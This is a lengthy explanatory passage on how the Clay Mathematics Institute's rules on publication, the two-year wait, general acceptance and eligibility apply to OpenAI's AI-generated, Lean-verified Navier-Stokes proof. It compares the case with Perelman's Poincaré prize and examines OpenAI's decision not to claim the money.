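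Even on the broad reading, the code would influence the institute indirectly. Referees and other mathematicians can run it, and the institute would learn of their confidence in the theorem from the journal's decision and general acceptance.

On either reading, relying on the code for any step in the article would be risky. If the article left out a difficult estimate because Lean had checked it, the institute might not consider the solution complete. OpenAI's paper is meant to give the whole argument in ordinary mathematics, which is safer.

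A journal could remove most of the doubt by refereeing the code and publishing it with the article. The code would then be part of the publication, so nobody would need to submit it separately. The journal would also have to preserve the software the code runs on, which is a pre-release version of Lean (4.34.0-rc2) and Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Both change often, and later versions may reject code that earlier ones accepted.

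### The way round, and whether a web page could use it

The institute can also accept an outlet that fails the usual test. Section 6(a)(ii) allows "a publication meeting a relaxed set of conditions". Under section 6(f), the institute consults experts it chooses in the problem's field. If they advise that a published solution is likely to be correct, it may relax or remove one or more of the four features in section 6(e). Its Scientific Advisory Board must recommend the relaxed conditions, and its Board of Directors must approve them. The provision would suit a case like that of Grigori Perelman, who posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online and never sent it to a journal.

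OpenAI's proof should easily pass the experts' part of this procedure. "Likely to be correct" is a modest standard for a theorem that a computer has checked, and leading specialists have already accepted the result. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved". *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, by the journalist Howlett, quotes Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago as saying "The Clay problem is settled", although he cares more about the unforced problem and was dissatisfied with OpenAI's use of a force. Neither remark counts as advice under section 6(f), because the institute did not ask for it. The institute may have asked for advice privately, but its confidentiality rule would keep that from the public.

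It is much less clear whether a PDF on a company's website counts as "published" under the rules. The institute has not addressed this, so any answer is an interpretation.

The argument for counting OpenAI's release as a publication starts with section 6(f), which lets the institute remove "one or more" of the four features, so it could remove all of them. The rules would then require only a publication that meets whatever relaxed conditions the board approves. In everyday English, publishing something means making it public, which OpenAI did on 8 September. The institute also has the final say on what the rules mean.

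The case against it is stronger. Section 6(f) applies to "a published solution", so it seems to require that the solution already be published and to relax only the standards for the outlet. Elsewhere in section 6, a publication has editors and referees, and authors submit their work to it. OpenAI was both author and publisher, and nobody independent decided whether the paper should appear. If posting a proof on one's own website were enough, authors could also largely avoid the ban on direct submissions by posting their proofs and waiting for the institute to look at them.

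An exception for a company's website would also conflict with what many mathematicians want. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* calls on mathematical organisations to demand publication in peer-reviewed journals, proceedings and books. It accepts press releases and blog posts as useful additions, but not as replacements for peer review or scrutiny by other mathematicians. The institute does not have to agree, but nothing in its update of 4 December suggests that it disagrees.

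The institute could therefore accept OpenAI's web page under section 6(f), but it probably won't while a journal might still publish the proof. It is more likely to use the provision for a new journal that MathSciNet does not yet list, or for a preprint server that keeps dated copies of every version.

If the institute accepted the web page, it would also have to decide when publication took place. The two-year period would end on 8 September 2028 if OpenAI's website qualified retroactively, but later if it qualified only from the day of the board's approval. The rules do not specify which date applies.

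## The two-year wait and general acceptance

The Clay Mathematics Institute must wait at least two years after a Qualifying Outlet publishes a solution before it can consider the solution for a prize. During that time, it leaves the checking to other mathematicians. Sections 4(b), 4(c) and 7 of its rules describe the wait and what follows.

### From publication to payment

The stages come in a fixed order:

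1. A Qualifying Outlet publishes the solution.
2. At least two years pass, while mathematicians around the world examine the solution.
3. The institute judges whether the solution has achieved general acceptance.
4. If it has, the institute decides whether the solution merits detailed consideration.
5. If it does, the institute appoints a special advisory committee of at least three people, at least two of them experts in the area of the problem.
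6. The committee examines the solution and reports to the institute.
7. The institute investigates further if it sees a need, and decides whether to award a prize.
8. The institute notifies the winner and delivers the prize within 90 days.

Only the two-year wait and the 90-day period have a fixed length. The committee must report "within a reasonable time", and the institute has no deadline for its own decisions. The institute can end the process before any committee meets by deciding that a generally accepted solution does not merit detailed consideration.

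The institute appoints its experts after mathematicians have accepted a proof, whereas a journal consults experts before most readers see the paper. The institute's committee therefore has little reason to recheck every estimate. Its members would probably spend more of their time on whether the solution fully answers the official question and on who deserves credit.

No one can apply to start this process, because under section 7 no body affiliated with the institute will accept "invitations, requests or demands" to recognise a solution. The institute promises to follow the field itself, and the rules describe a plausible solution as "effectively unmissable to all but the most superficial monitoring". The Navier-Stokes proof fit that description, and the institute acknowledged it within three days.

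### Elapsed time and rigorous examination

The rules contain two separate conditions that each last two years. Section 4(b) requires two years to pass after publication, whatever anyone does in the meantime. Section 7(a)(i) requires the solution to "survive rigorous examination" by the global mathematics community for at least two years. The institute alone decides what counts as rigorous.

A proof could complete the two-year wait after publication without having been examined for long enough. If specialists found it so hard to read that they put it aside for a year, they would have examined it for only one year when the wait ended. This could happen to a paper as long and difficult as OpenAI's.

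Examination can also begin before publication. Mathematicians have been able to study OpenAI's proof since 8 September 2026, but the rules are unclear on whether this early work counts. Section 7(a) begins "After publication in a Qualifying Outlet", which suggests that it does not. However, the examination requirement has no separate starting date, and mathematicians may well be examining the same argument before and after a journal prints it. The answer hardly affects the date of a prize, because the two-year wait applies either way.

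General acceptance requires more than survival, since a proof might survive for two years simply because few people tried to understand it. In judging acceptance, the institute may consider:

- the number and quality of articles, books and other publications in which independent researchers discuss the solution;
- the number and quality of conferences and other professional gatherings that discuss it;
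- the number and quality of awards that recognise it;
- any other factors that the institute considers "indicative of consensus".

The rules set no minimum for any of these. They do not mention formal verification, although the institute could include it among the other factors. A successful Lean check is evidence that a theorem is true, but the institute has to establish that mathematicians agree it is, so the check helps to the extent that it persuades them.

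### A worked timeline

If a qualifying journal publishes OpenAI's paper on 1 March 2027, the two-year wait ends on 1 March 2029, and in theory the institute could complete every remaining stage that day. The table shows this minimum and a more realistic schedule, in which the committee takes six months to report and the institute takes another month to decide. The last column adds a year of refereeing to that schedule.

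| Stage | Minimum under the rules | With seven months for report and decision | The same, after a one-year delay in refereeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal publication | 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2028 |
| Finding of general acceptance | 1 March 2029 | 1 March 2029 | 1 March 2030 |
| Decision to consider in detail, and appointment of the committee | 1 March 2029 | 1 March 2029 | 1 March 2030 |
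| Committee's report | 1 March 2029 | 1 September 2029 | 1 September 2030 |
| Award decision and notice to the winner | 1 March 2029 | 1 October 2029 | 1 October 2030 |
| Last day to deliver the prize | 30 May 2029 | 30 December 2029 | 30 December 2030 |

If the institute counted the examination period from OpenAI's release, it could find general acceptance slightly earlier, on 8 September 2028, but it would still have to wait until 1 March 2029 to go any further.

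A year's delay in refereeing postpones every later date by a year. Mathematicians might study the preprint thoroughly during that year, but this would not bring the prize sooner, because the two-year wait in section 4(b) starts only at publication.

A refusal could delay a prize much longer. Under section 8(c), the institute may award no prize if it cannot decide whether a solution is correct, who deserves credit, or whether an award is appropriate. It may reconsider if new information comes to light, but only after another two years, counted from when the information appears.

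Suppose the institute refuses a prize on 1 October 2029 because it cannot settle who deserves credit, and documents that resolve the matter appear on 1 January 2030. The earliest date for reconsideration is 1 January 2032. If the institute again needed seven months, it would decide on 1 August 2032 and have until 30 October to deliver the prize. The winner would receive the money more than five years after publication, even if nobody had doubted the theorem.

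### Who has checked the Lean proof

By December 2026 mathematicians broadly accepted that OpenAI's theorem is true, mainly because of the Lean check, which anyone can repeat. To pass, Lean must accept every step of the proof without added axioms or "sorry", a keyword that lets a programmer leave a gap in the proof.

There is little public record of who has done this. MathWorld cites an independent verification of Levent Alpöge's Riemann hypothesis proof by the communities that maintain the Lean language and its Mathlib library, one day after the proof was released. For OpenAI's Yang-Mills construction, it cites an assessment by a group led by David Gross that OpenAI named. It cites nothing similar for Navier-Stokes, and still lists that proof as a "proposed solution", while it lists the Riemann hypothesis as solved.

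The missing certificate is weak evidence about the theorem, because people can run the code without announcing it. It matters more for the prize, because the institute looks for publications and gatherings, and a check that nobody writes up adds little to the evidence it can consider.

Specialists in formal verification already treat the code as an established result. *Formalization of the Galerkin Construction for the Two-Dimensional Navier–Stokes Equations in Lean* (2026) lists it alongside other computer-checked theorems on differential equations.

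In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, the most detailed public study of the Lean code, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compare the code with OpenAI's written paper. They accept that the code establishes the theorem, but they dispute that the written argument must therefore be correct. An AI model that translates a proof into Lean succeeds when Lean accepts the result, so it may repair or replace steps in the written proof.

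They demonstrated this with a simple exercise. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a false proof of this, which factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). ChatGPT found the correct roots and returned a valid Lean proof. Anyone who checked only that Lean accepted the new proof would have thought the original was sound.

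Bastounis and colleagues then found two places where OpenAI's paper and code differ. One is in Lemma 8.6, which bounds the derivatives of the solution to an auxiliary equation. To bound n derivatives of the solution, the paper uses n + 4 derivatives of the input, and the code uses n + 5.

The paper's count is correct. Solving the equation loses one power of the frequency, so four extra derivatives leave terms that shrink like the inverse cube of the frequency. The sum of such terms is finite in two dimensions. The code proves the theorem with its weaker bound, so this mismatch doesn't invalidate either version.

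The other difference is in the argument that no second flow avoids the blow-up. Comparing two possible flows requires showing that pressure contributes very little far from the origin. The paper bounds this contribution using the size of the difference between the flows, while the code also uses the size of that difference's spatial derivatives.

The methods also differ. The paper relies on a published theorem about the Riesz transform, an operation that helps recover pressure from velocity. The code uses only the easiest case of that theorem, together with a Sobolev inequality, a standard way to bound a function by its derivatives.

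Bastounis and colleagues recommend that OpenAI's written proof go through the same peer review as any other proof, though they do not claim that it contains an error. Their examples support this advice by showing that the Lean check covers a somewhat different argument from the one a journal would print.

### What specialists have made of the argument

Mathematicians who tried to read the paper in September found it very difficult. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), they believed the proof was correct but had learned little from it. James Maynard of the University of Oxford said it had been very hard "to really extract any human understanding" from the proof.

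Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, complained that the paper doesn't distinguish important steps from routine ones or explain how its ideas fit together. He thought it could advance the field after "some serious re-writing".

Tristan Buckmaster called it "a terribly written paper". He was in a dispute with OpenAI at the time, but the other two mathematicians made much the same complaint. Buckmaster also criticized his own results with Alpöge, which he told NPR he had rushed out in response to OpenAI.

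OpenAI set up an advisory group on 21 September to help review and share new mathematical results. Its members include Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL in Lausanne, Switzerland. The group could help produce readable accounts, but the institute's list mentions publications by "independent researchers", so work from outside the company would probably count for more.

Lei and Ren began publishing their two-part account later that month. They call OpenAI's work "a major advance" on the Millennium problem. The second part gives the same growth rate for the fluid's speed as OpenAI's paper, in different notation.

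Lei and Ren also explain why OpenAI's construction needs a carefully shaped vortex. The amount of momentum a pulse transports depends on the square of its strength, so reversing the pulse does not reverse the transport. Locally, the construction uses two families of pulses, each transporting momentum in its own direction. Together they can supply only transport within the cone between those two directions. The vortex must therefore be shaped so that the transport it lacks falls inside the cone.

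Later corrections may require transport in directions that the large pulses can't produce alone, so small pulses are added to them. The main new effect comes from multiplying the old pulse by the new one, so it changes sign when the new pulse does, and the corrections can then point in any direction. Gómez-Serrano had found this kind of explanation missing from the original, and it reached readers within about two months.

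Other mathematicians have begun to use the result:

- Cao and colleagues, who built their study of blow-up forces on OpenAI's theorem, disclose that OpenAI's GPT Astra helped develop and check their arguments, so their paper is better evidence that people find the theorem useful than that they have checked its proof by themselves.
- *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) uses OpenAI's coordinates to revisit a known exact solution for flow between moving walls. It states that no refereed independent verification existed on 12 September, which is hardly surprising four days after the release.
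- *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) sets out criteria for a search for blow-up without a force. Alpöge and Buckmaster's November proof has since overtaken that search.
- *Finite-time blowup of the Euler equation without forcing* (2026) works from OpenAI's companion paper on the Euler equations and cites 26 of its subsections. This suggests close reading of that paper, but it does not help to verify the Navier-Stokes proof.

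Lei and Ren note that Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol have studied a related class of flows and proved that they stay smooth near a point when the force is analytic in space. Such work helps mathematicians see which features of OpenAI's construction are essential, but a citation may show only that someone has read the abstract. The institute may weigh the quality of publications as well as their number, so it can take this difference into account.

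Harvard CMSA, a mathematics research centre, announced a special lecture in the week of the release, covering OpenAI's result and the related work on forced Euler flows. A single lecture is a small start compared with the conferences mentioned in section 7.

Confusion persisted outside the specialist community. On 2 November, the Plus Maths podcast episode *Chris Budd* introduced the subject with a reference to "a lot of confusion about what has actually been proved and how". The guest was a University of Bath professor who has worked on the equations. General acceptance means acceptance by mathematicians, so public confusion need not count against the proof.

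As far as is publicly known, no refereed journal has yet published an independent account of the argument, and the proof has received no award. The institute could already find strong agreement that the theorem is true, but much less evidence that many specialists have worked through the proof.

### Whether a fixed wait still makes sense

The two-year wait is useful mainly because referees may miss a serious gap in a long proof, and the gap may come to light only when other specialists try to use the result. The best argument against the wait is that Lean, a proof-checking program, has already checked every step of OpenAI's formal proof, so another two years of reading can add very little to confidence in the theorem.

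Until recently, such a check would have taken far too much work for most research papers. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, compares the 17 hours that GPT-6 Astra needed with an estimated 132,800 person-hours for the same work by hand. For a 166-page paper, that is 800 person-hours a page. Even if the estimate is several times too high, few authors could have managed that much work when the institute revised its rules in 2018.

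The two-year wait is also a crude measure of scrutiny. It is the same length whether mathematicians study the proof intensely or neglect it, and it doesn't count any checking they do before publication. A slow referee can therefore delay a prize by a year without making anyone more certain of the result.

A defender of the wait can reply that the institute has to evaluate a written solution, and Lean has not checked OpenAI's text. The discrepancies that Bastounis and colleagues found appear harmless, but the team had to work slowly by hand and examined only a small part of the paper. Researchers who rely on an intermediate lemma as printed could waste months if it is wrong, even though the final theorem is true.

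The institute's rules are also meant to allow time for mathematicians to understand a proof. In September, leading mathematicians could barely follow the argument, but by November they had a readable account of it. If the institute had awarded the prize in the first weeks, it would have rewarded a proof that hardly anyone could explain. Questions of credit, which Lean cannot help resolve, may take even longer.

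Most of these are reasons to examine a proof carefully, but they do not show that every examination must last two years. The institute could drop the fixed period and still require general acceptance, waiting until enough specialists had understood the argument. That could take a few months for a short, clear proof with a reliable Lean version, and might take about two years for a proof as opaque as OpenAI's.

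Unlike a flexible waiting period, a fixed one protects the institute from pressure to decide quickly, particularly when a large company or a famous mathematician is involved, and treats every solver alike. These seem good reasons to keep some minimum, but weak reasons to insist on two full years after journal publication when a computer has checked the theorem and specialists have studied the proof since its release. The Lean check does not shorten the wait under the current rules, but the institute could do so under section 3(a), which lets it modify them.

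## The only award so far: Perelman and the Poincaré conjecture

The institute has awarded a Millennium Prize only once, in March 2010, to the Russian mathematician Grigori Perelman for his proof of the Poincaré conjecture. Perelman had never sent the proof to a journal, and he turned down the million dollars. His case is the closest precedent for OpenAI's proof, which no journal has published and for which OpenAI does not intend to claim the money.

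### What Perelman proved and what he built on

In 1904 the French mathematician Henri Poincaré asked how someone living inside a three-dimensional space could tell whether it was a sphere. His test was whether every loop drawn in the space could be shrunk to a point. Every loop on the skin of an orange can be, but a loop around the hole on the surface of a doughnut gets stuck. According to the conjecture, any closed three-dimensional space that passes this test is a sphere, however distorted.

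The American mathematician Richard Hamilton opened a route to a proof in 1982 with Ricci flow, an equation that changes a shape gradually according to its curvature:

∂g/∂t = −2 Ric(g)

Here g records distances within the shape, and Ric(g) measures its curvature. Ricci flow tends to even out curvature, much as heat spreads until the temperature is even. For a round three-dimensional sphere with starting radius r₀, the equation reduces to r² = r₀² − 4t, so a sphere of radius 2 shrinks to a point at time 1. Hamilton proved that if a space passes Poincaré's test and has positive curvature, it becomes rounder and rounder under the flow, so it must have been a distorted sphere from the start.

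Other spaces can develop singularities, where the curvature becomes infinite, before the flow has made them round. Hamilton could not handle these in general, and progress stopped. Perelman introduced a quantity he called entropy, which only increases as the flow runs. He used it to show that just a few kinds of singularity can form, each resembling a simple model. One can then cut out the region around a singularity and restart the flow.

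He also had to show that infinitely many singularities cannot occur in a finite time. If the first came after one second, the next half a second later, and so on, with each gap half the previous one, the flow would never get past two seconds. Perelman proved that this cannot happen. His argument also established William Thurston's geometrization conjecture, which describes all closed three-dimensional spaces and includes Poincaré's conjecture as a special case.

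### Seven years from preprint to prize

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 November 2002 to 17 July 2003 | Perelman posts three preprints online |
| 29 May 2003 | Bruce Kleiner and John Lott start posting notes on his argument |
| 25 July 2006 | John Morgan and Gang Tian post a book-length proof |
| August 2007 | The American Mathematical Society publishes their book in the institute's monograph series |
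| 2008 | The journal *Geometry & Topology* publishes Kleiner and Lott's notes |
| 18 March 2010 | The institute announces the award |
| 8 June 2010 | Landon Clay presents the prize symbolically in Paris, without Perelman |
| 1 July 2010 | The institute announces that Perelman has declined the money |

Mathematicians had good reason to be careful, because earlier proofs of the conjecture had failed. J. H. C. Whitehead published one in 1934 and withdrew it the next year. Perelman also wrote very concisely. Kleiner and Lott went through his first two preprints line by line and took three years to reach a final version of their account. Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu wrote another account for the *Asian Journal of Mathematics*. The Clay Mathematics Institute (2010) noted when it announced the award that five mathematicians in Europe had also found a different way to prove the last step of geometrization.

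The two-year wait did not start when mathematicians agreed that Perelman was right. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Annual Report 2010* (2010) describes as a "difficulty" the fact that, several years after his announcement, nobody had published a refereed proof.

The institute did much to solve this problem. It had already partly funded Kleiner and Lott's notes on the second preprint and held a workshop on that preprint at Princeton in 2004. It then supported Morgan and Tian while they wrote their book, and it managed the book's refereeing itself, consulting five experts. So it helped produce the publication that it later relied on as judge of the prize. That would be more worrying if the book were the only refereed account, but *Geometry & Topology* published Kleiner and Lott's notes before the institute made its decision.

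Two years after the book appeared, the institute convened a special advisory committee of Simon Donaldson, David Gabai, Mikhail Gromov, Terence Tao and Andrew Wiles. They considered whether the solution was correct and who deserved credit for it, and asked other experts for their opinions. The Scientific Advisory Board, on which Donaldson and Wiles also sat, then recommended the award, and the Board of Directors made the final decision about seven months after the two-year wait ended.

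The wait probably did little to persuade anyone that the proof was correct. Perelman had been offered the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 2006, a year before the wait began.

### The refusal, Hamilton and the money

The institute announced the prize without knowing whether Perelman would accept it, as Science News' *Million-dollar math prize awarded, but not necessarily accepted* reported. He had already declined the Fields Medal. In late June he called James Carlson, then the institute's president, to refuse the money. According to CBS News, he gave Carlson no reason, but he told the Russian news agency Interfax that his main reason was "my disagreement with the organized mathematical community". He considered its decisions unjust, and said his contribution to the proof was no greater than Hamilton's.

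The Clay Institute's formal citation names only Perelman, and Hamilton received no share of the prize. But a section of the announcement is about Hamilton. It calls him "the driving force" in developing the theory of Ricci flow and lists results of his that Perelman needed. The Moscow Times' *Perelman Rejects $1M Prize* therefore overstated the case when it described Hamilton as "ignored by the institute".

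Perelman's complaint has some merit. His proof uses Hamilton's equation, and one of Hamilton's inequalities is crucial to it. But Hamilton's programme had stalled at the singularities, and Perelman found the way past them. The institute chose to reward the person who completed the proof. It could have been more generous to Hamilton without denying that Perelman completed it, and section 8(b) of the present rules expressly allows the institute to name or reward earlier contributors.

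The money did not go to Hamilton after the refusal either. *Perelman Turns Down Millennium Prize* (2010) reproduces the institute's statement that it would find a way to use the money to benefit mathematics. The institute chose to finance the Poincaré Chair, a temporary position for early-career mathematicians at the Institut Henri Poincaré in Paris. The programme started in January 2013, according to Kelm's *Launch of the Chaire Poincaré* (2013), and the prize fund was to support it for five years. If the whole $1 million went into the programme, it received an average of $200,000 a year.

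Holders of the chair stayed between six months and a year. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Poincaré Chair* (2014) compares the position with the Miller Institute fellowship that gave Perelman time for research from 1993 to 1995. The 2018 rules have no provision for a refused prize, so if another winner declined, the institute would have to decide again what to do with the money.

### How the rules allowed the award

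Carlson told *Communications of the ACM* that publication was an easy way to delegate the first screening of solutions. Jaffe recalled in *The Millennium Grand Challenge in Mathematics* that within a year of announcing the problems, the institute received more than 600 letters, emails and manuscripts from people who thought they could solve at least one.

Jaffe was the institute's president when it drew up the original rules. In 2006, while mathematicians were still finishing their accounts of Perelman's proof, he acknowledged that a solver might not write out a solution in full, or might publish it outside a journal. The institute had left such cases to a future Scientific Advisory Board.

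Before 2018, the rules normally required a solution to appear in a refereed publication known around the world, but they also accepted "such other form as the SAB [Scientific Advisory Board] shall determine qualifies". To reward Perelman, the board could accept his preprints as another "form" of publication, or the institute could treat a refereed account by other people as publication of his solution.

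The institute's account suggests the second. If the board had accepted the preprints, the wait could have run from July 2003 to July 2005, and the lack of a refereed proof would not have mattered. The exception may still have played a part, since the book was only the third volume in the institute's monograph series and one could question whether the series had worldwide repute. The institute has not said which clause it applied to the book.

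### What changed in 2018

The revision replaced the short exception with the longer but narrower procedure in section 6(f). The old rules referred to another "form", which could easily have covered a preprint or a web page, while the current rules refer to "a publication" that meets relaxed conditions. OpenAI's PDF would have had a better chance under the old rules.

Formal power also moved away from the Scientific Advisory Board. Shipman (2000), in *Clay Mathematics Institute $1,000,000 Prize problems*, a summary posted six days after the problems were announced, noted that all important decisions belonged to that board. Under the present rules it only advises. The change may be smaller in practice, since the Board of Directors already had the final decision in 2010.

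Two other provisions disappeared, and both would have mattered for an AI-generated proof. One pre-2018 version of the rules excluded anyone who had not made "a major personal contribution to the understanding of the field" in the published solution. OpenAI's agents did the mathematics, so any OpenAI employee would have had trouble meeting that test. The same version said that, whatever the wording of the official description, the board would not investigate in detail a solution that was not a major advance. It also let the board reward work that resolved a problem without exactly matching that wording.

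The present rules follow the official description more closely. This helps OpenAI's proof, which establishes statement C as written but disappointed some specialists because it uses a force. Under section 7, the institute can still decide that a solution does not merit detailed consideration, so it could turn away a technically correct answer.

### How far the precedent reaches

Perelman's case strongly supports the view that someone other than the solver can write the qualifying publication. The institute counted the two years from Morgan and Tian's book, even though they did not discover the proof. If the institute reads the 2018 rules the same way, the two-part account by Lei and Ren could start the two-year wait for OpenAI's proof once a suitable outlet publishes it.

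They may also find somewhere to publish more easily than the usual preference for new results suggests. *Geometry & Topology* accepted an exposition of someone else's theorem because the theorem was so important, and a monograph series is an obvious place to publish more than 280 pages. The institute could help again by paying mathematicians to write an account or by holding a workshop on the proof. Its 2007 solution would be harder to repeat exactly, because section 6(e) now requires an outlet with a published refereeing process and a place on MathSciNet's list. If the institute arranged refereeing for a single book, that might not meet the refereeing requirement unless the institute relaxed it under section 6(f).

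A solver does not have to apply for the prize. Perelman never did, and the institute still spent years preparing to judge his solution. His refusal changed what happened to the money, but the institute still calls him the winner and labels the problem "Solved". The institute can therefore still evaluate OpenAI's proof, and make an award that nobody collects, even though OpenAI has announced that it does not intend to claim the prize.

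The Poincaré timetable is a poor guide to how long OpenAI's proof will take. At the same pace, a refereed account of the proof would appear in June 2031 and an award would follow in January 2034. But much of the delay in Perelman's case came from expanding three brief preprints into a complete proof. OpenAI, by contrast, released a long paper with the whole argument, and Lei and Ren had rewritten it within three months.

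In 2003 mathematicians also had no formal verification of Perelman's proof. They had to work through the argument to find out whether the theorem was true, so several teams understood it thoroughly by the time they trusted it. The Lean check of OpenAI's proof established the theorem before outside specialists had read the paper, so nobody had to understand the argument to verify it. Only one team has published a full reconstruction. The institute had much better evidence that mathematicians understood Perelman's proof when it considered his solution than it has now for OpenAI's.

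The largest difference is that Perelman's preprints carried his name, whereas OpenAI's paper names no individual. In April 2003 he lectured on the proof at several American universities, where mathematicians could question him. The committee had to weigh his contribution against Hamilton's, but nobody doubted who had written the three papers, so the institute could honour him without his cooperation. For OpenAI's proof, the institute would first have to decide whom to name in the citation, even if the recipient were free to refuse the award.

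## OpenAI's decision not to claim the prize, and who could receive it

In its announcement on 8 September, OpenAI wrote, "We do not intend to claim the Millennium Prize for this result." The only reason the announcement gives is that OpenAI's goal in releasing the proof was "to report on the substantial progress of our AI models".

OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize, but news outlets made this sound firmer than it was. *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (The Pioneer, 2026), for example, reported that the company will not claim the prize. OpenAI could change its mind, and it did not say what it would do if the institute offered it the money anyway. It is also unclear whom OpenAI meant by "we" in this statement. Elsewhere on the same page, the word sometimes means "the researchers and the agents" and sometimes the company. If the institute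 named an individual researcher as the winner, that person could fairly say that the company had not decided for them.

Daily Baltic was still reporting the same position on 3 December. In September, OpenAI's leaders talked to the press mostly about the model, and none of the remarks quoted here concerns the prize money. Sam Altman, the chief executive, admitted that the company had started the effort after hearing that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem. "We were curious if ours could do it too," he wrote on X, as Axios reported. Noam Brown said of the six open Millennium problems, "we didn't expect it to solve any". Sébastien Bubeck called the proof "a spectacular culmination" of the past year's progress, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026).

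### What there is to claim

The Clay Mathematics Institute's rules contain no procedure for claiming a prize, since the institute follows the field itself and takes no requests. The rules mention applying only in their last paragraph, which deals with lawsuits. Under that paragraph, "any person applying for or seeking award of a Prize" accepts the jurisdiction of certain courts in New Hampshire. The wording probably comes from a standard contract.

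OpenAI therefore declined to claim a prize that the rules give it no way to claim. It can still influence the outcome by choosing whether to send the paper to a journal or leave it on its website, whether to put people's names on it or keep the present by-line, and whether to accept the money if the institute offers it. The sentence of 8 September concerns only the last of these choices, and it doesn't commit OpenAI either way.

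The sentence also does not stop the institute from naming a winner, as Perelman's refusal showed. Section 8(e), which sets the 90-day limit for delivering a prize, does not require the recipient to agree first, so a refusal would normally come after the institute's decision.

### Why OpenAI might have declined

The Next Web argued that a company that had unambiguously solved a million-dollar problem would gladly claim the prize, so OpenAI must be unsure whether its result meets the criteria. The only evidence for this is the decision itself. On the page announcing its decision, OpenAI wrote that its result "resolves the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem" and named the two official statements it had proved, which suggests that it was confident. The argument also assumes that everyone who is sure of a solution wants the prize, but the only previous winner turned it down.

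A milder version is easier to believe, though it is also conjecture. OpenAI may have been certain of the theorem but unsure whether a company could win the prize, or unwilling to spend years on refereeing and examination to get it.

The prize is also small compared with the computing bill, which ran to millions of dollars. It would cover a fifth of the bill if the total was $5 million, or a tenth if it was $10 million. The prize works out to roughly $7.70 per million tokens of the agents' output on Navier-Stokes, or about $3.30 per million tokens of their output on all the problems. OpenAI would also probably have had to wait until at least the end of 2028 for the money.

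Declining the prize cost OpenAI very little, as the figures show, but its motive is a guess. OpenAI did not mention the size of the prize as a reason. A small sum is also a poor reason to turn down an honour, because the company could have accepted the prize and given the money to a university.

The timing suggests that a dispute over credit played some part in the decision. After the Lean check finished on 6 September, OpenAI contacted Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who it believed had also solved Navier-Stokes, and offered to release the results together and recognise their priority. OpenAI is therefore unlikely to have been counting on the prize. Buckmaster made his complaints public the night before OpenAI's release, so the company knew when it published that people would argue about where its ideas came from. Claiming a million dollars the next day would have made that argument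 worse.

Still, OpenAI never linked the two matters, and if it hoped to calm its critics, it did not succeed with all of them. On the same day, theHigherGeometer (2026), a commentator on the mathematicians' social network Mathstodon, objected that senior mathematicians tend to leave a problem alone when they hear that a colleague's student is working on it. The commentator wrote that a multibillion-dollar company had instead heard that someone might have solved a problem, put all its resources into the same problem, and then announced that it did not want the prize.

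OpenAI's own explanation for not claiming the prize has the best support, because it is in writing and fits the rest of the page. The company wrote that it wanted to inform the world about the pace of AI progress and what to expect from its next models. It called the proof "a snapshot in time", then discussed how fast it should pursue further advances. Daily Baltic reported that the company wanted recognition for its models' success, which is a less flattering description but not an unfair one.

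OpenAI's explanation is incomplete, since a company can report on its models and also accept a prize. Perhaps OpenAI preferred to present the theorem as a test result. Claiming the prize would have made the company a competitor in mathematics and required it to explain who had the ideas. The stated reason and the small sum together probably explain the decision, and the quarrel over credit made it easier.

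### What section 8 allows

Section 8(a) lists four possible outcomes of an evaluation.

| Outcome | What it would mean for OpenAI's proof |
|---|---|
| No prize | The theorem stands, but nobody receives the $1 million |
| A prize for one person | The institute picks a single researcher, or treats the company as a person |
| A prize divided among "multiple solvers of a Problem or their heirs" | Several researchers share the money, possibly with authors of earlier work |
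| A small award for a counterexample that leads to a reformulated problem | Not available, because section 5(b) assigns Navier-Stokes to the standard procedure |

Section 8(d) adds that "any person who is not a disqualified person" in connection with the institute may receive a prize. The rules define "disqualified person" by reference to section 4946 of the US Internal Revenue Code, but they do not define "person" or "solver". Any answer about whether AI systems or companies are eligible is therefore an interpretation, which the institute can overrule because section 3(a) lets it interpret and modify its rules.

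Under Section 4946 of the tax code, the insiders of a private foundation include its substantial contributors, its directors and officers, and close members of their families. Companies, partnerships and trusts also count if such insiders together hold more than 35% of them. The code penalises many financial dealings between a foundation and its insiders, so the institute has a reason to exclude them from its prizes.

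Whether someone is a disqualified person does not depend on how they found a proof. OpenAI would be a disqualified person if it had been a substantial donor to the institute, or if the institute's insiders held more than 35% of OpenAI's voting power. A researcher at OpenAI would be a disqualified person only if they had a personal tie to the institute, such as marriage to one of its directors.

Section 8(d) also mentions members of the institute's Scientific Advisory Board or Board of Directors. The sentence makes more sense as a ban, since these people advise on the prizes and award them, but its clumsy wording could also mean that they are eligible.

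### Whether an AI system could win

An AI system almost certainly cannot receive the prize under the present rules. Delaware law governs them, and Delaware's code defines "person" to include corporations, companies, associations, firms, partnerships and societies as well as individuals. The word "include" leaves the list open, but everything on it is either a human being or an organisation through which human beings act, and a computer program is neither. A program also cannot own money, so the institute could not pay it the prize.

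Reading section 8(d) as making persons eligible without excluding everything else is strained, because such a rule would achieve very little.

The word "solvers" in section 8(a) seems to fit an AI system better, since OpenAI's agents solved the problem in the ordinary sense, but the provision continues with "or their heirs", and software has no heirs. It would also be hard to say which system had won, because thousands of agents and more than one model took part. Even if the prize were divided equally among the agents, there would be nobody to pay.

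Four days after the release, theHigherGeometer wrote that the institute "can't give an AI the prize", and imagined it going instead to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa for their earlier work. The post gives no source for the claim that an AI can't receive the prize. The rules do not explicitly bar it, but that is the natural reading of section 8.

The institute could still mention the AI system in the citation, the text that explains what a prize is for, since nothing in the rules prevents it. A citation that left out the agents would be misleading about how the proof came about.

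### Whether OpenAI could win as a company

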